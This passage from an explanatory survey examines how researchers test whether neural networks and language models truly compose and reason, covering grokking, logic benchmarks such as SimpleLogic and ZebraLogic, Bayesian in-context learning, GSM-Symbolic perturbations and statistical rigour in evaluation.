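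In language, the kind of variety added to the training data matters. Moisio and colleagues count constructors, the different ways to build a type of phrase. "A cat" and "the mice" come from one constructor, while "a cat on a mat" comes from another, so adding a thousand nouns doesn't add any noun-phrase constructors. They varied the number of constructors in over a hundred versions of SCAN and in versions of COGS, and generalization improved as the number rose, about equally in lexical and structural tests. This is evidence against the view that transformers are inherently worse at new structures than at new words. They could do worse on new structures because datasets like COGS contain many words but few structures.

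### When a new combination is not a new task

A test can overstate a network's ability to compose functions even when it shares no combinations with the training data. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small transformers to apply a sequence of functions to a short string of letters. Suppose one function returns the most frequent letter and another sorts letters alphabetically. The two give the same result in either order, because sorting a single letter changes nothing and sorting a string doesn't change which letter is most frequent. A network that has memorised the results for one order can therefore answer correctly for the other without composing the functions.

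To remove this shortcut, Pruthi and colleagues used six functions that each replace every letter with another according to a random table, so different sequences almost always do different things. They trained networks on 80% of the sequences and tested them on the rest. Networks that gave only the final answer scored 0% at every length from two to six functions, while those that also wrote the intermediate strings were almost perfect.

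With a more varied set of functions, including sorting and finding the most frequent letter, many sequences are equivalent. Networks that gave only the final answer scored 70% on these functions when every test sequence had an equivalent in training, and 4% when none did. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that a test combination should count as new only if its overall effect is new. This is a good standard for sequences of functions, and it casts doubt on earlier successes that didn't meet it.

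The advantage of the networks that wrote steps could come from writing the steps, from extra information in their training, or from both. The first intermediate string is the output of a single function, so these networks were trained directly on single functions, while the others saw only the result of the whole sequence.

Writing the steps did not help when functions appeared in unfamiliar places. Pruthi and colleagues measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for one position in the sequence is

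*D* = Σᵢ *q*ᵢ log(*q*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is how often function *i* fills that position in training and *q*ᵢ is how often it does so in the test. They averaged this over positions. Suppose there are two functions, and one comes first in 90% of training sequences but only 10% of test sequences. Then, with natural logarithms, *D* = 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 1.76 for the first position. If the proportions match, *D* is zero. Accuracy fell steadily as the average grew, with and without written steps. A network can therefore see every function thousands of times and still be unable to use it in a position where it was rare.

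### Training long after the examples are learned

A network sometimes gets all its training examples right but fails on new ones until much later in training. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking". Boshi Wang and colleagues studied it in *Grokking of Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2024), using invented facts about invented entities. Given facts such as "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", the network had to output the year Barack's wife was born without writing out intermediate steps.

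After very long training, the network could answer new questions that combined two facts if both facts had already appeared in other combined questions, but not if it had learned them only separately. It could, however, compare two entities, such as by saying who was older, even when it had learned the facts only separately.

The difference probably comes from where the network stores facts. To answer the question about Barack's wife, it must identify Michelle in its early layers and then look up her birth year in later ones. If training never required looking up her birth year as a second step, the later layers may not store it. A comparison doesn't have this problem, because the network can look up both ages in parallel in the early layers. This explanation suggests that using the same weights in every layer would help, because a fact learned in one layer would be available in all of them.

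*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a network of this design on 40,000 facts, 2,000 of which appeared in training only on their own. The network learned its training examples after about 100,000 steps, but took about another 200,000 to consistently find the intermediate entity in questions about those 2,000 facts. Its answers to these questions stabilised only after a million steps.

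Most of this wait disappeared when He and colleagues added training questions that used each reserved fact in both the first and the second position, and the network reached the same method within 300,000 steps. They argue that the network learns how to combine facts early on, and that the long delay is the time it takes for the reserved facts to become usable by that method.

When the added questions used the reserved facts only in the second position, test accuracy still rose late in training, but the network no longer found the intermediate entity in its middle layers. Late success on new questions is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the intended steps.

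In a more demanding test after training, He and colleagues taught the networks 2,000 new facts. Networks that had learned the intended steps could use a new fact in the first position almost at once. When the new fact was needed in the second position, they found the right intermediate entity but not the answer. Sharing weights across layers was not enough to make a new fact usable in every position. The study covered only networks with shared weights, so its results may not apply to ordinary transformers.

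### Learning one thing after another

In most of these experiments, all the training examples are available from the start. *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* (Redman, Johnson and Robinson, 2026) presented them in three stages. Each puzzle is a chain of statements in shuffled order. Each variable takes the value of the previous one in the chain, either unchanged or flipped, and the network has to work out all the values. Each stage used a different kind of flip. The researchers compared BERT, an ordinary transformer, with ALBERT, which uses the same weights in every layer.

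BERT and ALBERT both learned chains of four. On chains of five and six, ALBERT generalised well, while BERT did no better than chance. ALBERT also learned the second and third kinds of flip faster than the first, which suggests that it reused some of what it had learned. BERT benefited less. But both networks forgot each kind of flip almost completely once training moved to the next.

ALBERT and BERT both failed when the task required combining what they had learned in different stages. ALBERT recovered if the researchers gradually introduced training data that combined the stages. BERT did not, and the researchers attribute this to a shortcut that had become fixed early in training. So architecture matters here as well as training, and training that would have helped at the start may not help later. The networks and puzzles were small, so large models may behave differently.

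### Does reinforcement learning teach composition?

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model already produces at least occasionally, so some researchers think it merely brings out abilities the model acquired in pretraining.

One way to test a training method is to control which skills the model has beforehand. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) does this with invented functions on strings. A language model first learned each function separately. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for correct answers to combinations of functions. Afterwards it could solve new combinations, including longer ones than it had practised. Training on worked examples with the same data didn't have this effect.

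Because the functions were invented, the model can't have seen these combinations in pretraining. The experiment is therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning does more than retrieve stored answers. But the model may have already learned from computer code and mathematics how to feed the result of one procedure into another, and reinforcement learning may only have made it use that general ability more. The model also wrote out its steps, so the result doesn't apply to a single forward pass.

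Before reinforcement learning, researchers could ask the model each combined question hundreds of times to check for an existing ability. If correct answers are more common than guessing would produce, the training probably made an existing ability more reliable. If the model almost never answers correctly before training but succeeds on new combinations afterward, it has probably learned something new.

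### Composition or interpolation?

Many of these successes came after researchers widened the training data. One could object that the networks are only interpolating, because with enough coverage every test case lies close to some training case. Lake and Baroni concede part of this. They conclude that their method works when a new language resembles the training languages, even if the query is unlike the study examples, but that the method alone won't enable a standard network to generalize further.

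But a network trained with high coverage may still be composing rather than interpolating, since people also learn words and rules from many examples. To tell which it is doing, researchers can measure how much coverage it needs as the number of parts grows. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, there are 10,000 combinations. A network that represents colour and shape separately might need about two combinations per value, or 200 in total, while one that needs three quarters of all combinations would have to see 7,500. With 1,000 colours and 1,000 shapes, the first network would need 2,000 combinations and the second 750,000.

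An experiment could therefore increase the number of parts and measure how many combinations the network must train on to reach, say, 95% accuracy on the rest. The network is composing if that number grows in proportion to the number of parts, and interpolating if it grows in proportion to the number of possible combinations. Uselis and colleagues measured the effect of coverage with the number of values fixed at each dataset's maximum, so their three-quarters figure does not show which of these happens as the number of values grows.

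A second experiment would teach the network a new part after training has finished. The network would learn the part only on its own, then have to use it in every position, in combinations whose overall effect is new by Pruthi and colleagues' standard. It couldn't succeed just by interpolating between old combinations, because none of them contains the new part. The experiment by He and colleagues comes close to this. Their networks passed when the new fact came first and failed when it came second.

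## Comparing answers with logical and probabilistic inference

An exact engine, such as a theorem prover or a program that calculates probabilities, can solve as many new problems as researchers generate. They can train a network on problems from one generator, test it on problems from another, and compare its answers with the engine's. In logic, the right answer depends only on the facts and rules in the problem, so a network that has learned to apply the rules should do well on problems from either generator.

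### Chaining rules

Suppose a problem gives two facts and three rules about Alice:

- Alice is kind. Alice is brave.
- If kind and brave, then calm.
- If calm, then wise.
- If wise and rich, then proud.

Forward chaining goes through the rules repeatedly, each time adding the conclusion of every rule whose conditions are already established. The first round adds "calm" and the second adds "wise". The third adds nothing, because no fact or rule makes Alice rich. So "Alice is wise" is true, and proving it takes two steps. "Alice is proud" is false, which here means only that the rules don't prove it.

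*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduces a large space of such problems called SimpleLogic. Each problem has 5 to 30 adjectives and up to four times as many rules, and takes at most six steps to solve. The sentences follow a fixed template and the meanings of the adjectives don't matter, so the network needs no knowledge of the world.

They first proved that BERT, the transformer from the experiment on learning in stages, could represent the solution. They set its weights by hand so that the first layer parses the text and each later layer performs one round of forward chaining. This version answered every problem of up to ten steps correctly. They then trained BERT by gradient descent on 560,000 problems to see whether training would find an equally good solution.

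The problems came from two generators. The rules-first generator picks facts and rules at random, then computes the answers by forward chaining. The answers-first generator randomly labels each adjective true or false, then picks facts and rules consistent with those labels. Both generators can produce any SimpleLogic problem, but with different frequencies. The table gives BERT's accuracy by the number of steps a problem needs.

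| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first | Rules-first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules-first | Answers-first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Answers-first | Answers-first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Answers-first | Rules-first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

Training on both kinds of problem at once raised accuracy on both. But when Zhang and colleagues slightly changed the answers-first generator so that true statements tended to have more alternative proofs, accuracy on six-step problems fell to 55.2%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

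### How counting rules can pass for reasoning

Zhang and colleagues traced part of the failure to what they call statistical features, properties of a problem that correlate with its answer. The simplest is the number of rules. An extra rule can't undo a proof but may make a new one possible, so statements are more likely to be provable when there are more rules. Among rules-first problems, the answer was "true" 49.9% of the time when there were 38 rules and 92.7% of the time when there were 80. A network can therefore guess well on long problems by estimating how many rules there are. Adding the rule "if tall, then funny" to Alice's problem would have no bearing on whether she is proud, but it would push such a network slightly towards "true".

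This correlation exists in both generators but differs in strength, so a network that relies on it does badly when the generator changes. To check that BERT did rely on it, Zhang and colleagues discarded training problems until "true" and "false" were equally common at each number of rules up to 80. They generated extra problems to keep the dataset the same size. A network trained on this balanced set scored 68.1% on six-step answers-first problems, up from 57.3%.

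The remaining errors probably come from other features, such as the number of facts or the average length of a rule. Balancing several features at once quickly becomes expensive. If a share *p* of some group of problems has the answer "true", and *p* is more than half, then discarding the surplus leaves a fraction 2(1 − *p*) of the group. To end up with as many problems as before, researchers have to generate

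*k* = 1 / (2(1 − *p*))

times as many. For rules-first problems with 15 facts, *p* is 0.908 and *k* is between five and six. If the rules also have a certain average length, *p* rises to 0.975 and *k* to 20. With exactly 58 rules as well, *p* is 0.991 and *k* is about 56.

Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that BERT had not learned to reason is convincing for long chains but less so for short ones. The network trained on rules-first problems got 99.3% of two-step and 96.0% of three-step problems right on the other generator, so it may have learned a method that works for short chains and relied on cues for longer ones. The network trained on answers-first problems learned much less, since its accuracy on the other generator had already fallen to 66.9% at one step.

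The experiment also covers only networks that learn from final answers alone and produce their answer in a single forward pass. It doesn't show how well a network would do if it learned from correct steps and wrote out its own steps, as the MicroPy network did.

*The Bicameral Model* (2026), which couples two language models through their internal states, shows a similar gap. The pair solved 93.2% of new logic puzzles from the generator that had made its training puzzles, but only 64.7% of those in ZebraLogic, a standard collection. But ZebraLogic's puzzles also have different formatting and categories of things to match up, so the drop could come from unfamiliar wording as well as from faulty inference.

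### Logic puzzles

Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, generated a thousand puzzles in which a solver has to work out who lives in which house. In one, Arnold, Eric and Peter live in three houses in a row. They drink milk, water and tea, and their hobbies are photography, cooking and gardening. There are six clues:

1. Arnold is not in the first house.
2. Eric drinks milk.
3. The photographer is not in the first house.
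4. The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker.
5. Arnold drinks water.
6. The milk drinker is not in the second house.

By clue 4, the milk drinker has a neighbour on the left and so can't be in the first house. Clue 6 rules out the second, so Eric, who drinks milk, is in the third house and the cook is in the second. Arnold, who drinks water, must then be in the second house, which leaves Peter in the first with tea. Eric must be the photographer and Peter the gardener.

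With *N* houses and *M* attributes, there are (*N*!)ᴹ ways to fill in the grid. This puzzle has 216, while the largest in the collection, with six houses and six attributes, have about 10¹⁷. Lin and colleagues also measured difficulty by counting how often Z3, a widely used solver, hit a contradiction and had to backtrack. Simple forward chaining usually solves a puzzle with no such conflicts, however large it is.

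In early 2025, OpenAI's o1 solved 81.0% of the puzzles and DeepSeek-R1 solved 78.7%. The best model not trained to write long chains of thought solved 36.2%. Accuracy dropped steeply as the puzzles got larger. Lin and colleagues took this "curse of complexity" to suggest inherent limits on how well the models of the time could reason.

Later models have largely overcome it at these sizes. Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B Thinking ranks first on LLM Stats' *ZebraLogic* leaderboard with 97.3%, or 27 errors in 1,000 puzzles. The hardest category has 200 puzzles, so even if all 27 errors were there, the model solved 86% of the category, compared with 17% for o1-preview. The puzzles are public, so some models may have seen them in training, but testers can check by generating new ones.

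Scores on such puzzles depend heavily on how much a model is allowed to write. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench*, Waugh (2026) tested models on 300 puzzles of 20 kinds, including Sudoku, from a Japanese community whose members rarely post solutions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, since replaced by newer models, solved 0.3% with reasoning turned off and 27.0% at its highest reasoning effort. On a smaller set of 84 puzzles, its score rose from 20.2% to 56.0% when it could make moves one at a time and use a program to identify any rules its moves had broken.

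A correct final grid also doesn't show that each step followed from the clues, so some researchers use an engine to check the steps too. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) requires models to write proofs in a very simple formal language that a program can check. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) uses a solver to determine whether an intermediate deduction is valid, contradicts the clues or adds anything new. Producing a chain of valid, informative steps from a cue such as the number of rules is much harder than producing a correct final answer from it.

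### When believable content changes the answer

An exact engine ignores what the words in an argument mean. The argument "All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers" has a true conclusion that doesn't follow from the premises. Replacing "roses" with "cats" keeps the premises true but makes the conclusion false. Both people and language models do better when logic and belief agree, which researchers call a content effect.

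Psychologists disagree about what people's errors on such arguments show. Some infer that ordinary reasoning never separates the form of an argument from its content. Others think people have formal logical abilities, but that other processes, such as biases or how they interpret the question, interfere. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, point out that language models' errors are ambiguous in the same way.

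The useful test compares a model's accuracy on arguments of the same form with believable, unbelievable and meaningless content. If accuracy is high only when logic and belief agree, the overall score mostly reflects the model's knowledge of the world. If accuracy falls somewhat when they conflict but stays well above chance, the model is probably sensitive to the form of the argument too.

### Probability: predicting the next toss

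In probability, the engine's answer is a number. Suppose 90% of the coins in a box are fair and 10% are biased, landing heads nine times out of ten. Someone draws a coin, tosses it three times and gets three heads. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the coin is biased is now

*P*(biased | HHH) = (0.1 × 0.9³) / (0.1 × 0.9³ + 0.9 × 0.5³) ≈ 0.39

The probability that the next toss is heads is then 0.39 × 0.9 + 0.61 × 0.5 ≈ 0.66. The proportions in the box are the prior probabilities, and the revised value of 0.39 is a posterior probability.

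A network can learn to give this answer without anyone programming Bayes' rule into it. We draw millions of coins from the box, toss each one several times, and train the network to predict the next toss. Among sequences that begin with three heads, about 66% continue with a fourth, and the usual loss, −log *p*, is lowest on average when the network's prediction equals that share. A network trained this way on samples from a chosen prior is called a prior-fitted network. Most of the computation happens in training, after which the network needs only a forward pass for new data.

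A trained network's answers can match probabilistic inference very closely. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) compares a transformer with an exact formula for the best prediction on a mixture of several families of problems. On a thousand test prompts, the gap was below 0.01, and it nearly vanished once the prompt contained three or four examples. *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?* (Reuter, Rudner and colleagues, 2025) tests a harder task, producing samples from the whole posterior. For several common statistical models, the network's samples were similar in quality to those from standard methods that run a long calculation for each dataset. The match often held even when the test data came from a different distribution, according to a summary in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026).

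Changing the distribution is a less straightforward test of probabilistic inference than of logical inference, because the right answer depends on the prior. If we took coins from a second box in which half are biased, the probability of a fourth head would be 84%. A network trained on the first box would still answer 66%, which would be wrong for the second box even though the network had reasoned correctly from what it had learned. Before counting such an answer as a failure, testers should compare it with the answer from an inference engine that uses the network's training prior.

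### Are language models Bayesian?

Some researchers think a language model does something like probabilistic inference, even though nobody chooses a prior for it. Like Lake and Baroni's network, a language model can learn a new task from examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Xie and colleagues proposed in 2022 that a model does this by inferring which of the many concepts behind its training text produced the prompt, much as we inferred which kind of coin produced three heads.

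Since we don't know a language model's prior, we can't calculate what it should answer. We can still check whether its predictions are consistent with any prior at all. For data whose order doesn't matter, such as coin tosses, a Bayesian's predictions must form a martingale, meaning that imagined future data should not change them on average. After three heads, our Bayesian gives heads a probability of 66%. Another head would raise this to 72% and a tail would lower it to 55%. Weighted by how likely each is, the average is

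0.66 × 0.72 + 0.34 × 0.55 ≈ 0.66

*Learning Source Structure* (2026) recounts that researchers derived this condition for in-context learning in 2024 and found that language models violate it. This is good evidence that the models don't perform exact Bayesian inference of the simple kind in the coin example. But a model that treated the order of the tosses as informative, as order is in most text, would also violate the condition, even if its Bayesian updates were exact.

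The test also requires a network that can generate imagined data from its own predictions. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) describes a transformer that is trained to choose actions and can't be checked directly for the condition. The paper also introduces two variants that can generate such data.

### The Brown University experiments

Loo and colleagues at Brown University compared language models with people and with a Bayesian model that has logical concepts built in. The Brown Daily Herald's *LLM reasoning has striking similarities with human cognition, Brown researchers find* reported on the work in January 2026. Learners had to work out the meaning of an invented word, such as "wudsy", from examples. They saw a set of objects that varied in size, colour and shape, said which ones were wudsy, and then saw the correct answers before the next set. The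 word's meaning was one of 112 hidden rules, each with about 75 objects.

Thirty-four of the rules needed only connectives such as "and", "or" and "not", as in "circle or blue". On the last quarter of the objects for these rules, GPT-4 was right 98.7% of the time and people 93.2%. The other 78 rules involved comparing an object with the rest of the set, as in "the only blue object". On these, GPT-4 scored 73.7%, people 79.2%, and Google's small model Gemma-7B 78.4%.

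Loo and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to state its rule each time. For the simpler rules, its classifications agreed with the stated rule 96.3% of the time. Its final rule was equivalent to the true one in 44.1% of cases, compared with 82.4% for the Bayesian model. GPT-4 tended to string features together. For example, it gave "blue or (yellow or green circle)" for "circle or blue", which is correct but roundabout. It never stated a correct comparative rule, so its above-chance accuracy in classifying objects under those rules came from approximations.

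In another experiment, they trained Gemma-7B further on people's answers and tested how well it predicted people's answers to new lists of objects. Its predictions accounted for 84.8% of the variation in those answers, significantly more than the Bayesian model's. When they left 20 rules out of this training, the model predicted answers on those rules about as well, but the training barely helped on two rules involving majorities and minorities, concepts that none of the training rules used.

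This is strong evidence that a network without built-in logical operators can predict how people learn such rules. Researchers had fitted both models to human answers, but the comparison isn't quite even because the extra training adjusted about 2% of Gemma's parameters, which is well over a hundred million. Jake Russin, a Brown researcher who was not involved, told the Herald that language models learn to predict human language, so their human-like behaviour may be imitation rather than a sign of shared principles.

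Loo and colleagues argue that the language model is unlikely to be merely implementing the Bayesian model, because it fits human data better and produces different rules. But they found the better fit with Gemma and the different rules with GPT-4, so no single model showed both. They acknowledge that their results don't show whether the language model and the Bayesian model differ in their logical concepts or in the procedure that combines them.

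Matching people is also a different goal from matching an exact inference engine. When Loo and colleagues trained Gemma on the correct answers instead, its accuracy rose to 92.7%, but its answers accounted for only 57.6% of the variation in people's answers.

### The case for keeping an explicit engine

A sound prover guarantees that its conclusions follow from its premises, and no score on a finite test can give a network that guarantee. One way to keep it is to have the language model only translate the problem into a formal language and leave the inference to a solver, as in LINC and Logic-LM. The system in *Logic.py* (2025) also works this way, and it solved 91.4% of the ZebraLogic puzzles with a constraint solver and 24.9% without one.

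*From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues, 2026) added a way to catch bad translations. Each of these puzzles has exactly one solution, so if the solver finds none, the translated clues must be too strict, and if it finds several, they must be too loose. In either case, the program prompts the model to revise them. With a 24-billion-parameter model, this system solved 97.9% of the ZebraLogic puzzles.

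The guarantee applies only to what follows from the translation. A model that translates "left of" as "right of" may produce a different puzzle that also has one solution, and the solver will then return the wrong grid.

The comparison with language models working alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because Skaisgiris and colleagues limited output on ZebraLogic to 4,096 tokens. The limit affected their own system too. Using OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, their system solved only 33.5% of the largest ZebraLogic puzzles, but it solved 94.2% of even larger puzzles when the limit was 30,720 tokens. Working alone, gpt-oss-20b solved none of these larger puzzles because it always ran out of tokens before answering.

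In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Tenenbaum (2026) argues more broadly for engines that reason about probabilities. A language model would translate what people say into probabilistic programs, which describe how the world might be and how likely each possibility is. An inference program would then work out what to believe or do. Because the language model would only have to interpret language, it could be much smaller than today's largest models.

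Tenenbaum's main argument is that minds learn from very little data. A mouse learns to move objects around to reach its goals without language or a massive body of training text. Tenenbaum infers that brains start with a capacity to build models of the world and reason with them. This is a good argument for starting with more structure than a blank network has, but a less persuasive one for an explicit inference engine, because a mouse's brain is itself a network of neurons, and its inborn structure need not resemble a probabilistic program. Tenenbaum also acknowledges that systems built around such an engine are far less developed than large language models.

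In Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, a language model suggests extra points and lines for a geometry problem and a symbolic engine deduces what follows, so the system's successes are evidence about a network's ability to find useful constructions. DeepMind's AlphaProof provides better evidence about what a trained network can infer, because its network proposes the proof steps and the proof language Lean checks them.

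### Symbols do not bring composition for free

*Grounding vs. Compositionality* (Shahid and Rothe, 2026) uses pictures of puzzles such as Sudoku to test the assumption that a network that reliably turns what it perceives into symbols will also combine those symbols in new ways without further help. The systems tested are neuro-symbolic, meaning that they combine a network with explicit rules. They represent these logical rules as smooth functions so that gradient training can improve how well an answer satisfies them.

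Shahid and Rothe tested three kinds of novelty. In the first, the training clues used only some of the digits, such as 0 to 4, and the test clues used the rest. In the second, the test added arithmetic constraints to the familiar rule that all digits in a row must differ. The third required longer strategies made of familiar rules. A network trained to go from the picture to the finished grid in one step failed to generalise. A network that refined its answer over several steps, with training at every step, did well on all three.

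These results are good evidence that having symbols is not enough. Shahid and Rothe go further and conclude that reasoning needs its own training objective. But the successful network, unlike the other, could take several steps and was also trained on each of them, so the extra steps alone might explain some of the improvement. In the arithmetic test, the researchers also gave the system the new rules explicitly, so its success there shows that it could use them, which is easier than discovering them.

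### From matching answers to the process inside

Even a perfect match with an exact engine would not show how a network finds its answers. Two theorem provers can agree on every problem even though one works forward from the facts about Alice and the other works backward from "Alice is wise" to what would make it true. Similarly, a network could match the results of Bayes' rule using a different method. *Learning Source Structure* describes a proof that a transformer can run several statistical procedures on the examples in its prompt and choose between them by checking which predicts best.

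Matching answers can still rule out some processes. If a network agrees with the engine on problems from many generators, including some where counting the rules gives the wrong answer, it isn't just counting rules. Each new generator can rule out the shortcuts it makes unreliable, but may leave others that nobody has thought of.

Errors are often more informative than correct answers, because different processes fail on different problems. If accuracy falls as proofs get longer, regardless of the number of rules, the network may have too few computational steps to complete them. If its answers change when someone adds an irrelevant rule, it is probably using a statistical cue. A network that accepts invalid arguments mainly when their conclusions are true is drawing on its knowledge of the world. In each case, the network may still apply the right rule some of the time, so an answer that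 differs from the engine's shows that the network's method isn't fully reliable, but not that it lacks one.

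## Changing familiar problems and making them longer

Companies rarely publish the training data of their large language models, so outside testers usually can't check whether it included a test question. If it did, the test is contaminated, and the model may have memorised the answer. Testers can check for memorisation without seeing the data by changing surface details, such as names and numbers, while keeping the problem's structure, or by keeping its rule and requiring more steps. A model that has only memorised the familiar version should do worse in both cases.

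### New names and numbers

GSM8K is a public collection of about 8,500 grade-school maths problems. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of them into templates and filled in each template 50 times with new names and numbers. It also made harder versions by adding clauses. One problem asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The answer is $31. Adding a clause that lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes changes the answer to $24, and adding a second clause that takes 25% off bills above $10 changes it to $18.

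Another version adds a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't change the answer. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, all of which could write out their steps. The table gives the accuracy of four of them.

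| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

GSM-Symbolic hypothesised that the models of the time could not do genuine logical reasoning and instead tried to replicate reasoning steps from their training data.

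### How large a drop has to be

The drops in the third column are small enough that chance could explain many of them. If a model has a 90% chance of solving each of 100 questions, the standard deviation of its score is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points, so luck alone could raise or lower its score by 6 points.

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) reanalysed the published scores this way in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*. Only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new names and numbers, and one did significantly better. Two of these four differences may be errors in the original table, which gives Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b the same scores and standard deviations on the new questions as their instruction-tuned versions. Ivanova and colleagues found weak evidence of a real decline across the models as a group.

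For a model that gets 79% right, like Gemma2-9b-it, the same formula gives a standard deviation of 4.1 points. Its actual standard deviation among the 50 sets of questions was only 3.0, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had also been struck by how much each model's score varied. In a later version of their paper, they defend a test that treats the score on the original 100 questions as exact, but they accept that their results are not significant under the assumptions of Ivanova and colleagues.

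The new questions may also have harder arithmetic. One original problem has a total of 62 toys, while its template allows only totals between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in this problem right 86.6% of the time with numbers like the original ones and 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers. This 4.5-point difference is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points, but it comes from only one template.

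In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran the test on 20 of the open models, using a statistical method that allows for some questions being harder than others. Eight models showed a significant change, but four of those changes were no longer significant after a correction for the size of the numbers.

Długosz and colleagues then varied the worked examples in the prompt to find out what was going wrong. The small model phi-2's performance drop disappeared when it wrote code and a computer did the arithmetic. Gemma-2b's disappeared when the examples listed every quantity before starting the solution, which suggests that it had trouble keeping track of which number belonged to which object. For two other models, the only explanation they found was learned patterns. All of these models have fewer than 30 billion parameters, so the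 findings may not apply to the largest models.

On a test of 100 questions, a 3-point drop is weak evidence, while a 30-point drop needs an explanation. A 10-point drop may be meaningful if the arithmetic is equally hard in both versions and people don't show a similar drop. Mirzadeh and colleagues write that a student who understood the mathematics would not vary as much as the models, but they did not test any students.

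To make the comparison, testers should give people both versions too. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 95% to 85% and students' accuracy falls from 90% to 82%. The model's drop is only 2 points larger, but its errors have tripled while the students' have not quite doubled. Testers should therefore report both the drop in points and the relative increase in errors.

### Irrelevant, or only meant to be?

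Ivanova and colleagues found that irrelevant clauses caused statistically significant drops in accuracy for every model, so chance cannot explain them. But the clauses may be misleading, since a reader might reasonably think that someone who mentions five small kiwis means them to affect the answer.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports a March 2026 retest with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its questions with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones. On all 945 usable questions, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then checked the added clauses and judged only 117 of them irrelevant. On the questions with those 117 clauses, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, drops not statistically distinguishable from zero.

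This is good evidence that the models don't simply turn every number in a problem into an operation. It is weaker evidence that models have improved, because the drop also disappeared for GPT-4o, which was in the original study. With only 117 questions, the test could have missed a real drop of a few points.

A bigger problem is that a language model classified which clauses were ambiguous. If language models share a weakness, this check could remove the questions that reveal it. For example, it rejected a clause saying that the items had been on sale for €12 each last month, which most people would probably ignore when working out today's price. In the original study, o1-preview made a mistake of this kind. The question gave the current prices of some school supplies and added that prices had been 10% lower last year. The model took 10% off and answered $261.90 instead of $291. Testers could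 give the clauses to people to find out which are ambiguous.

### Familiar tasks with unfamiliar rules

A more demanding change is to alter a convention that a task normally relies on, such as counting in base ten. In base nine, 25 + 17 is 43. Five plus seven is twelve, which is one nine and three, so we write 3 and carry 1. Someone who understands carrying can adapt, but memorised base-ten sums give the wrong answer, 42.

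*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) calls such variants counterfactual tasks. The researchers tested models including GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2 on 11 of them, according to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023). The models consistently did much worse on these than on the ordinary versions, whether or not they wrote out their steps, but in most cases better than chance. The researchers also checked separately whether each model had understood the changed condition. For base nine, such a check could ask which number comes after 28 (the answer is 30). GPT-4 usually passed these checks, so misunderstanding the instructions does not explain most of its errors.

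These results, which are also old, suggest that the models had some general ability but relied heavily on familiar conditions. People would probably also make more mistakes in base nine, at least at first, and we wouldn't conclude that they can't add. A fair comparison would give people and models the same explanation and space to work out the answer.

### Controls from psychology

In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recommends borrowing the methods psychologists have long used to study babies and animals, who can't be asked what they know. Her best-known example is Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s that seemed to answer arithmetic questions by tapping its hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner or when the questioner didn't know the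 answer, because the horse had been reacting to unconscious signals in people's faces.

Pfungst removed information that should not have mattered, but testers can also remove information that a correct answer depends on. Mitchell describes an AI system that did well on questions about diagrams in scientific papers. It could still answer them when researchers left out the diagrams, because the wording of the questions was associated with the correct answers. If a tester deletes a necessary number from a maths problem and a model still gives the original answer, the model has probably memorised it.

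Mitchell also recommends testing new variations of each question, studying the types of errors systems make, and having independent groups repeat experiments, which she thinks AI researchers seldom do. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, she warns that exams designed for people rest on assumptions that may not hold for AI systems, which can memorise far more and may use different shortcuts.

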